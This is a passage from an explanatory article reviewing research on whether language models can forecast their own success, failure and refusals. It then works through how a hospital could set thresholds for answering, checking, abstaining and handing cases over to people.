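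The choice of tasks may also make the forecasts look more informative than they would be on ordinary tasks. The contracts left out the 676 tasks on which the models' results had differed, so a model needs only a sense of which tasks are hard for language models in general to forecast well on the rest. Benchmarks that mix very easy and very hard questions may have the same effect.

### Forecasts during a long task

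Barkan and colleagues also tested forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 of them, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

Most models' forecasts did not improve as they worked on a task, even though they were learning more about it. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, separated success from failure reliably better in their final estimates than in those made after the first call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

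The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on those they went on to fail, so their AUROC improved in the early steps. Later, confidence on the failing tasks caught up, and AUROC fell below its starting value. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered when they reviewed their submitted work. A developer who wants to stop hopeless attempts could therefore learn more by asking these models for their confidence early in an attempt than near the end.

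### When a forecast of failure is wrong

Claude Opus 4.5 was extremely underconfident in an informal experiment by an independent researcher. It estimated that it had a 15 per cent chance of correctly multiplying a pair of 15-digit numbers by hand, then got all ten problems right. At a 15 per cent success rate, it would have solved one or two on average.

Ten problems of one kind are a small sample. Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70 per cent, and they are not evidence of how well the model forecasts on other tasks. In the main part of the experiment, the researcher also ran each condition four times and discarded the most unusual run.

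The instructions may explain much of the error. With a simple prompt, the model solved only the four problems with the smallest numbers in an earlier set of twelve and gave up on the rest. It solved all twelve when the prompt required it to attempt every problem and check each answer by a second method. Its forecasts of failure may have been roughly right about what it would do by default, but wrong about what it could do with better instructions. The forecasts also depended on whether it had to do the work. For nine-digit numbers, its stated confidence was 0.1 per cent when the prompt asked only for an assessment, and 15 to 25 per cent when the prompt also asked for solutions.

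An advance forecast therefore needs a clear description of the attempt, including any tools, checks and instructions the model will have. If a developer skips the attempt because the forecast is low, an error like this one stays hidden. Running a random sample of the tasks that the model predicts it will fail would reveal such errors.

### Predicting a refusal

Models can also predict whether they will refuse a request for safety reasons. Although a safety refusal is not a failure, we can similarly ask whether a model is more trustworthy when it predicts that it will refuse or when it predicts that it will comply.

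*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics such as weapons and fraud, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance 3 times. The published rates imply that a little under 80 per cent of its refusal predictions were correct, compared with more than 99 per cent of its compliance predictions.

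Not all the other models shared this imbalance. GPT-5.2, for example, wrongly predicted refusal 45 times and compliance 55 times. The likelihood ratios below follow from the sensitivity and criterion that Gondil reports. Here a negative criterion means a model predicts refusal readily.

| Model | $d'$ | Criterion | Likelihood ratio, predicted refusal | Likelihood ratio, predicted compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
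| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 11 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 4.6 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 36 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 10 | 6 |

As with forecasts of success and failure, the prediction a model makes less readily is the stronger evidence. This is why the two Claude models differ despite their similar sensitivity.

These sensitivities are far higher than the values below 1 for commercial models predicting whether they know the answer to a trivia question. A request for bomb instructions is obviously harmful, but a trivia question doesn't show whether a particular model knows the answer. Predictions were much worse when the model's behaviour varied. For requests that GPT-5.2 refused in one wording out of three, its $d'$ was only 0.51. Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and suggests that models move sharply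 from complying to refusing. But three responses cannot produce a refusal rate of one half, so the experiment could hardly have found such requests.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines part of the request but offers something else. Counting only full refusals reduces GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89 to 57 per cent.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

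A model may forecast failure because it detects a gap in its own knowledge, or because the question resembles others that are hard for any language model. The forecast could be correct in either case, but only the first would involve self-knowledge.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models for yes-or-no forecasts on six sets of questions and compared the models in pairs. If models know their own abilities, one that says it can answer a question should usually do better on it than one that says it can't. They measured this with a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the more confident model always did better and 0 if confidence made no difference. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these weak relationships disappeared when the comparison included only models with similar overall accuracy.

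One model's forecasts therefore matched another model's results about as well as they matched its own. There was an apparent exception on an easier set of mathematics problems, with an average correlation of 0.072 that did not depend on differences in accuracy, but it came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding on a forecast, so they were not predicting in advance.

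Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models on each set for the same forecast 20 times. They compared the share of "yes" replies with the average forecast of all the models. The table shows how well each measure predicted the chosen model's results.

| Questions | Model | AUROC, own forecasts | AUROC, all models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
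| Several academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The average did better in six of the seven comparisons and nearly tied in the seventh. This alone does not rule out self-knowledge, because averaging many forecasts removes random errors that could hide a weak private signal in any single forecast. The pairwise comparison is better evidence, though a yes-or-no reply may also leave out some of what a model could report. In fact, a simple program that counted features such as hedges in the models' explanations of their forecasts often predicted success better than the forecasts did.

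The models' shared sense of difficulty was also limited. On general knowledge, their common ranking of questions by confidence correlated at 0.59 with their common ranking by performance, but the correlation was only 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed in both their forecasts and their results. The models mostly recognised questions that nearly all of them would get right or nearly all would get wrong. Barkan and colleagues used only these kinds of task for their contracts.

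### Delegating questions and changing answers

Some evidence supports the other side. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models through their choices instead of asking them how confident they were. In the "delegate game", a model sees a teammate's results on earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right as possible between them. The model had already answered the same questions alone, so Ackerman could check whether it delegated those it had got wrong.

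Most of the newer models did this better than chance. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic, question length and, where available, human ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between having been right before and choosing to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the uncertainty in the model's earlier token probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5.

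An earlier report on the same experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found correlations of at most 0.32 without these controls. If a model got half of the questions right and delegated half of them, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that it would have got 66 per cent of the delegated questions wrong, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The report also found large differences in how readily models delegated. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The pattern was similar when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate does not fully explain it.

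Delegating also rarely helped. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Models sometimes relied on misleading signs of difficulty. For example, several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on such questions.

These results can be consistent with those of Moran and Whiting. Ackerman controls mainly for visible features and difficulty for people, but a question may be easy for people and hard for language models, or the reverse. A model that could predict which questions other models get wrong would still seem to have self-knowledge after these controls. Controlling for other models' results on the same questions would test this.

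The "second-chance game" is harder to explain by difficulty alone. Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman also told them, in a separate run, that their earlier response had got lost. If a model changed 10 per cent of its answers in that run and 40 per cent in the game, it achieved a third of the possible increase:

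$$\frac{0.40 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.33.$$

Many models changed their answers more often in the game, though the best did so only about half as much as they should have. Some could have done so by choosing more randomly. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested could explain the results on both sets of questions. These models mostly switched to what had been their second choice, without becoming more uncertain overall.

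This suggests that some models can predict their own answers. But a model could predict its answers perfectly and still forecast its failures poorly, because predicting an answer doesn't require predicting whether it's correct.

### Ratings of effort

Other self-ratings may predict failure better than confidence does. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. A high effort rating counts as a forecast of failure. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence. The best rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average, although picking the best rating after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability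 were more often the best predictors on tasks that mainly required recall.

Those ratings came after the attempt. In a further experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six models to reflect on one or more qualities before a hard task and let them abstain. They scored abstention by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that avoided a wrong answer with the share of wrong answers avoided. Five of the six models scored higher after reflecting on effort than after reflecting on confidence, but the difference was clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.594 against 0.487) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.546 against 0.468). The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, scored much lower after reflecting on effort (0.060 against 0.176).

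A model can raise its F1 by abstaining more often, so a higher F1 does not necessarily mean better forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2 per cent of the tasks right when it had to answer them all. If it had abstained on every task, its F1 would have been 0.84, higher than any score in the experiment.

Accuracy on the tasks the models chose to answer is better evidence, since abstaining at random would not raise it. Claude's was 39.4 per cent after reflecting on effort and 35.2 per cent after reflecting on confidence. But the reflection may also have changed the answers. When DeepSeek reflected on effort, ability and confidence together, it got 53.4 per cent of its attempted tasks right, with an F1 of 0.479. If it had given the same answers as when it had to answer every task, its F1 would have been at least 0.63. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better answers rather than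 better choices about when to abstain.

Larger models also gave the same tasks lower effort ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues see this as a sign that the ratings reflect the model as well as the task. But a lower average rating does not show that a model can identify which particular questions it can answer, and Moran and Whiting found no self-knowledge of that kind.

### Training models to forecast

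Training can improve advance forecasts considerably. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* tested a method that makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in separate conversations, says whether it knows the answers. When it says it knows an answer, it earns two points if its answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong. When it says it doesn't know, it earns one point either way. The method then shifts the model's parameters towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeats the process. If it rewarded only accurate forecasts, a model could score well by answering everything wrongly and always predicting failure.

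The likelihood ratios in the table are derived from the study's published percentages for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Stage | $d'$ | Says it knows | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 0.20 | 54% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5B | After training | 0.93 | 38% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3B | Before training | 0.29 | 18% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3B | After training | 1.02 | 51% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
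| 7B | Before training | 0.64 | 36% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7B | After training | 0.94 | 68% | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Training improved sensitivity in all three models, but it also shifted their criteria. The largest model predicted success much more often after training, so its success forecasts became slightly less informative and its failure forecasts much more informative. A developer who had measured which kind of forecast to trust would have to measure again after such training.

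The improvement carried over to a format that the training had never used. When the 3B model could write "I don't know" instead of answering, its choice matched whether it knew the answer 78 per cent of the time after training, up from 60 per cent. The improvement also carried over to new facts. The researchers taught the 1.5B model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then trained its forecasts on ordinary trivia. Its $d'$ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model could not have learned from its original training data which of these answers it knew, but it may simply have recognised the questions it had just studied.

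In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The average correlation between forecast and result on new topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of this rise may come from the change of method, because the models wrote the earlier forecasts as numbers, while the later ones came from a trained readout of their internal activity.

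On questions unlike those in training, the forecasts mostly followed how consistently the model would choose the same option, whether or not that option was right. Yax and colleagues measure consistency as

$$1 - \frac{\text{entropy of the option probabilities}}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97 per cent to one wrong option out of four and 1 per cent to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. A forecast based on consistency would predict success.

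Qwen3.5-9B showed this problem on medical questions. Its forecasts correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81), and it predicted success on many questions that it almost always got wrong. It never put its chances below 25 per cent, the level of blind guessing, although its real chances were often lower. A low forecast was a fair warning because it usually meant that the model was undecided between the options, but a high forecast meant that the model would keep giving the same answer, even if that answer was wrong.

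The forecasts did follow accuracy on arithmetic, where the correlation between the two reached 0.99 for Qwen3.5-9B. The test problems there were close in difficulty and type to those in training, so the model could learn how well it did on each type. The medical test covered specialties that were not in the training data, such as ophthalmology, so the model could not do the same there, even though it had trained on nearly all the other topics in the set. A hospital that trains a model to forecast its own mistakes would therefore need marked answers from each specialty where it plans to use the model.

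## Setting the rule for answering, abstaining and handing over

A forecast helps a hospital only if it changes what happens to a case. The hospital could use the model's answer as it stands, have someone check it, leave the question unanswered, or pass the case to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how serious a mistake would be.

### The break-even probability

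Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - k(1-p)$ points on average, so the model should give it only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > k.$$

The threshold is 50 per cent if a mistake loses as many points as a right answer earns, 90 per cent if it loses nine times as many, and 99 per cent if it loses 99 times as many. Leaving a question unanswered may also do harm, for example by making a patient wait. If that loses $b$ points, the threshold falls to $(k-b)/(1+k)$.

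Chow (1970) showed that a threshold of this kind is the best rule for a machine that can reject a case instead of classifying it. Researchers who apply it to language models often use other scoring scales. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives $1-\tau$, $-\tau$ and 0 for the same three outcomes. The thresholds are then $t$ and $\tau$, and setting either to 0.9 gives the same threshold as a $k$ of 9.

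The second form of the rule, which uses odds, shows when a forecast is good enough to act on. At a base accuracy of 80 per cent, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before any forecast. For the invented model with a 90 per cent hit rate and a 60 per cent false-alarm rate, a success forecast raises the odds to 6 to 1 and a failure forecast lowers them to 1 to 1. The model should therefore give every answer if $k$ is below 1, only the answers it marks as successes if $k$ is between 1 and 6, and none if $k$ is above 6.

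### Checking and handing over

With more options, the rule needs more than one threshold. Suppose a quick check costs $c$ points and catches a share $q$ of wrong answers, which the system then withholds. A person who takes over the case costs $h$ points and is right with probability $r$. The average scores are

$$\text{answer: } p - k(1-p), \qquad \text{check: } p - k(1-q)(1-p) - c, \qquad \text{hand over: } V = r - k(1-r) - h.$$

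Comparing neighbouring options gives an upper threshold, above which the answer can go out unchecked, and a lower one, below which the case should go to the person:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \frac{c}{kq}, \qquad p_{\text{lower}} = \frac{V + c + k(1-q)}{1 + k(1-q)}.$$

For example, suppose the system loses 9 points for a mistake. A check deducts 0.2 points and catches 80 per cent of errors, while handing over to the person deducts 0.3 points and the person is right 95 per cent of the time. The system should then answer without a check when its chance of being right is above 97 per cent, check between 79 and 97 per cent, and hand over below 79 per cent. If the check instead deducts 0.5 points and catches only half of the errors, checking is never the best option, and the system should answer above 92 per cent and hand over everything else.

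The person's mistakes matter as much as the model's. If the person were right 90 per cent of the time instead of 95, handing over would lose 0.3 points on average, and abstaining would be better. The relevant accuracy is the person's on the cases the model hands over, which may be harder than average for people too.

The threshold for skipping a check works only if answers above it are very reliable, but with some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, even answers with a stated confidence of 100 are not. Handing over cases below a low-confidence threshold helps only if the person would handle them better than the model.

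A system can also hand a question to another model. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues used meta-$d'$ to measure how well each model's confidence predicted its accuracy. A program then learned from these measurements which model to trust for a given task. The combination was more accurate than the individual models.

### A thousand questions

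The table below divides the invented model's answers to 1,000 questions among its four confidence levels, at a base accuracy of 80 per cent. The last column gives the odds that an answer is right, which is also the largest penalty for a wrong answer at which answering is worthwhile.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right | Worth giving if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
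| 95% | 320 | 20 | 94% | 16 points |
| 80% | 240 | 40 | 86% | 6 points |
| 60% | 160 | 60 | 73% | 2.7 points |
| 30% | 80 | 80 | 50% | 1 point |

If the hospital treats a confidence of 30 per cent as a failure forecast, the model flags 160 answers, half of them wrong. Of the 840 unflagged answers, 120 are wrong, or one in seven. A flag is therefore a good reason to review an answer, but reviewing only the flagged answers would miss 60 per cent of the errors.

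Whether to review the unflagged answers depends on how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose a review costs 10 dollars and a missed error costs 100. With a perfect reviewer, reading the flagged answers costs 1,600 dollars and saves 8,000. Reading the rest costs 8,400 dollars and saves 12,000, so the hospital should review every answer.

Now suppose the reviewer catches only 80 per cent of errors and also rejects 5 per cent of right answers, with each wrong rejection costing 50 dollars. Reviewing the flagged answers still gains 4,600 dollars, but reviewing the others loses 600, because the reviews and wrong rejections cost 10,200 dollars and the errors caught save only 9,600. The hospital should then review only the flagged answers, even though the unflagged ones contain most of the errors.

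A stricter rule would release only the answers with a confidence of 95 per cent. The table compares this rule with the flagging rule, assuming the system withholds the remaining answers and nobody reviews them.

| Rule | Answers given | Of which wrong | Score if a mistake costs 0.5 | Score if it costs 2 | Score if it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every answer | 1,000 | 200 | 700 | 400 | −1,000 |
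| Withhold flagged answers | 840 | 120 | 660 | 480 | −360 |
| Give only answers at 95% | 340 | 20 | 310 | 280 | 140 |

Withholding the flagged answers scores higher than the strict rule when the penalty for a mistake is below 4 points, and lower when it is above 4. The two rules differ on 500 answers, 80 per cent of which are right, and answers with that accuracy break even at a penalty of 4 points. When the penalty is between 2.7 and 6 points, an intermediate confidence threshold scores higher than either rule. At 4 points, for instance, giving only the answers with a confidence of 80 or more scores 320, while the other two rules each score 240.

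If the hospital does have reviewers, the choice depends on how many answers they can review. If they have time for only 160, they should read the flagged answers, which contain 80 errors, compared with an expected 32 in a random sample of the same size. If they have time for 660, the hospital can release only the answers at 95 per cent without review, which would leave 20 errors unreviewed instead of 120.

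### Measured gains from answering selectively

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reports the accuracy of three small models on TriviaQA when each answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, as measured by token probability. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | All questions | More confident half | Less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 21.6% |
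| Llama-3 instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 82.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 45.3% |

The gains were larger for the models with more informative confidence, as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* also found when it ranked all four of its models. But the model that gains most is not necessarily the best one to use. Giving all the answers in the Llama-3 base model's more confident half is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 2.8 points, whereas for Gemma-2 it is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 4 points. Gemma-2 also loses more correct answers by abstaining, because it would have got 45 per cent of the withheld questions right.

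A separate program can choose answers better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained an added component to predict which were right. They compared this selector with a filter that used the probability the original model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. Both methods used marked answers to convert scores into probabilities, and both released an answer only if its probability was above 65 per cent in one test and 85 per cent in another.

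Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector answered 30.9 per cent of new TriviaQA questions and the filter answered 20.2 per cent. When they answered, the selector was wrong 14.5 per cent of the time and the filter 23.0 per cent. Without the conversion, the original model's probabilities were so overconfident that the filter released 71 per cent of the answers. Of those, 36 per cent were wrong, and the filter scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question.

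Selecting by confidence can also backfire. In the study of whether models can predict their own refusals, each prediction came with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Gondil suggests relying on predictions with the top rating and sending the rest to a person. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy, all predictions | Share with top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy of the rest |
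|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | about 94% |

The rule works well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it leaves only 15 per cent of the predictions for a person to check. Llama's accuracy falls as its confidence rises, so the rule would keep its worse predictions and send the better ones to be checked, and raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help. Llama predicted refusal too readily, and many of those wrong predictions must have had the top confidence rating.

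### When the model applies the rule itself

The simplest way to use a threshold is to state it in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. This works only if the model acts on its confidence, and models often don't. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then showed them the odds on a prediction market and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model, in any version of the test, bet more than 79 per cent of the time on the side its own estimate favoured. The GPT models often bet against their own estimates in most cases.

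Nearly all the models had bet on the correct side in a practice round with a fair coin, so they could do the calculation. The market odds might have led a model to revise its estimate of an event's probability, but moving the estimate part of the way towards the market price would justify only a smaller bet on the same side.

In another test, Pal and colleagues gave the models a search tool that would always find the right answer and told them to use it only when unsure. For some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence had almost no relation to whether the model searched. The average correlation between calibration and consistent behaviour was also weak, at 0.17 across the experiments.

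Stating the penalty for a mistake may not help either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points on three tests, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was high. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. But at a penalty of 10 points, they should have answered only when they were at least 91 per cent sure.

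When the researchers, rather than the models, applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Every model still scored lower than it would have by never answering. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89 per cent, far above its accuracy, so many wrong answers still passed the threshold. A rule applied from outside the model therefore needs probabilities based on marked answers, not the model's stated confidence.

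Other experiments gave the models a threshold directly. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than $T$ per cent confident and otherwise to ask for help, with $T$ ranging from 0 to 100. They then estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to do either:

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6.$$

If a model followed the instruction exactly, its $T_{50}$, the threshold at which it asks for help half the time, would equal its confidence. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 per cent, its $T_{50}$ was about 46 per cent, so it often asked for help when the instruction told it to answer. At a confidence of 54 per cent, it would ask for help half the time even with a threshold of zero. Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured confidence. They used token probabilities from an earlier run, and GPT-4o may have relied on another estimate.

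The multiplier also varied between models, from 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B to 1.80 for GPT-4o, and only DeepSeek-V3's was close to 1. The prompt that made GPT-4o so cautious hardly affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings and use the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter more than the number. In Kumaran's later study, GPT-4o abstained on 72 per cent of SimpleQA questions with a cautionary prompt and 35 per cent with a neutral one. With both prompts, all the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, so the wording shifted their criterion for abstaining without removing their ability to tell the two apart.

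Moon found an even stronger effect of wording in 12 versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 75 per cent, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. On up to 40 per cent of the questions, one model abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one, or switched back and forth, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right.

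Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this. In a further test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two of the larger models Moon also tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

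These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Moon notes that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

### When the questions change

A threshold that worked when the hospital chose it can fail later if the questions become harder. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, only the prior odds change, so the odds for each confidence level become

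$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a_{\text{new}}/(1-a_{\text{new}})}{a_{\text{old}}/(1-a_{\text{old}})}.$$

A fall in base accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent divides all the odds of a correct answer by four. The invented model's unflagged answers go from 86 to 60 per cent correct. If each mistake loses 4 points, a model that withholds only its flagged answers gains 240 points per 1,000 questions before the fall and loses 750 after it. Even its answers at 95 per cent confidence then only break even. The hospital might not notice the fall from the number of flags alone, which rises only from 160 to 250.

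Terven and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they used their TriviaQA selector on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without adjusting it. The share of wrong answers among those it released rose from 14.5 to 43.0 per cent, and its score fell slightly below zero, the score for always abstaining. Correcting some marking errors by hand moved the score closer to zero, but not clearly above it. The selector's AUROC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.79, so more than base accuracy had changed, and the formula alone would not have repaired the threshold.

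Moon used graded TriviaQA answers to set a threshold of 75 per cent and applied it to PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. The models answered 29 per cent of the questions and scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. In the other direction, a threshold set on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, which is a less harmful mistake when wrong answers have serious consequences.

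### Enforcing the rule from outside

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested how much a rule outside the model can achieve. Sixteen models did two-part tasks, with each part drawn from a different subject, such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and counted a subject as weak if the model scored below its own median there. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak subjects that the model answered on its own and got wrong.

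| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| Scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| Outside system enforces the decision | 0.143 |

Showing the models their scores made no difference, and telling them what to do with the scores helped only a little. The outside system cut confident failures by 76 per cent. But in the 11 models for which Wang reports the drawbacks, the share of parts that models handled alone fell from 89.8 to 45.7 per cent, and the share they got right without help fell from 32.4 to 21.0 per cent of all parts. The models would have got 38.7 per cent of the handed-over parts right.

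Some of the improvement comes from how it is measured. A part that the system hands over can't count as a confident failure, so handing over everything would reduce the rate to zero. Wang also found that routing by subject led to far fewer confident failures than routing by the model's confidence, at the same number of handovers. However, the rate only counts failures in weak subjects, which are exactly the parts that routing by subject hands over, so a fair comparison would count errors in every subject.

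Handing over should make more tasks succeed, and whether it does depends on who takes them over. The people and tools that received 540 parts from the system were right only 50.2 per cent of the time. A helper of that quality would still raise overall success from about 37 to 47 per cent, and a perfect one would raise it to 72 per cent. These figures imply that handing over breaks even when the helper is right about 30 per cent of the time, before counting the cost of the helper's work.

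An outside threshold also compares well with training a model to abstain. If a model gets a share $e$ of all questions wrong and withholds a share $w$ of its answers, the error rate among the answers it gives is

$$\frac{e - wG}{1-w},$$

where $G$ is the share of the withheld answers that are wrong. This is the predictive value of a failure forecast. For the invented model, $(0.2 - 0.16 \times 0.5)/0.84$ gives 14 per cent, or 120 wrong answers out of 840. Training can reduce the error rate by raising $G$ or by making the answers themselves better.

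*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects for TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions. It compares TruthRL with the original models, using an outside confidence threshold to withhold the same share of the original models' answers. Across nine combinations of model and question set, $G$ averaged 84.3 per cent for TruthRL. For the original models with the threshold, it averaged 59.5 per cent when confidence was based on token probabilities and 84.6 per cent when it was based on whether repeated answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers rather than from choosing better when to abstain.

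The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and added an outside threshold. At the same coverage (the share of questions answered), the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. This advantage is modest, and the outside threshold did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The larger benefit is that the hospital can change the threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often it answered.

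### Choosing, testing and revising the thresholds

A hospital could set its thresholds as follows.

1. Put a cost on a wrong answer, an unanswered question, a check and a handover, all in the same unit, and calculate the upper and lower thresholds from them.

2. Have the model answer a sample of the hospital's own questions, including those it would rather decline, and record its confidence. Mark the answers and count how many are right at each confidence level, separately for each specialty. A hundred may be too few. With one of Moon's models, a 75 per cent threshold based on 100 marked answers did worse than always abstaining, while one based on 200 did better.

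3. At the high end, let answers skip the check only at confidence levels where the share of right answers is reliably above the upper threshold. For a threshold of 97 per cent, this takes about 100 answers at that level even if none is wrong. If no level qualifies, check every answer.

4. At the low end, give the same cases to the people who would take them over. Hand over only at confidence levels where their accuracy justifies the cost.

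5. Program both thresholds into the software around the model instead of the prompt. Test them on new questions against three simple alternatives: answering everything, abstaining on everything, and handing over the same number of cases at random.

6. In use, review a random sample of the answers that go out unchecked, and have the model answer a random sample of the cases it hands over. The first sample finds errors without a warning, and the second finds needless handovers.

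7. Repeat the count for both ends whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of cases changes. Until the new results are in, raise the upper threshold if the cases seem harder.
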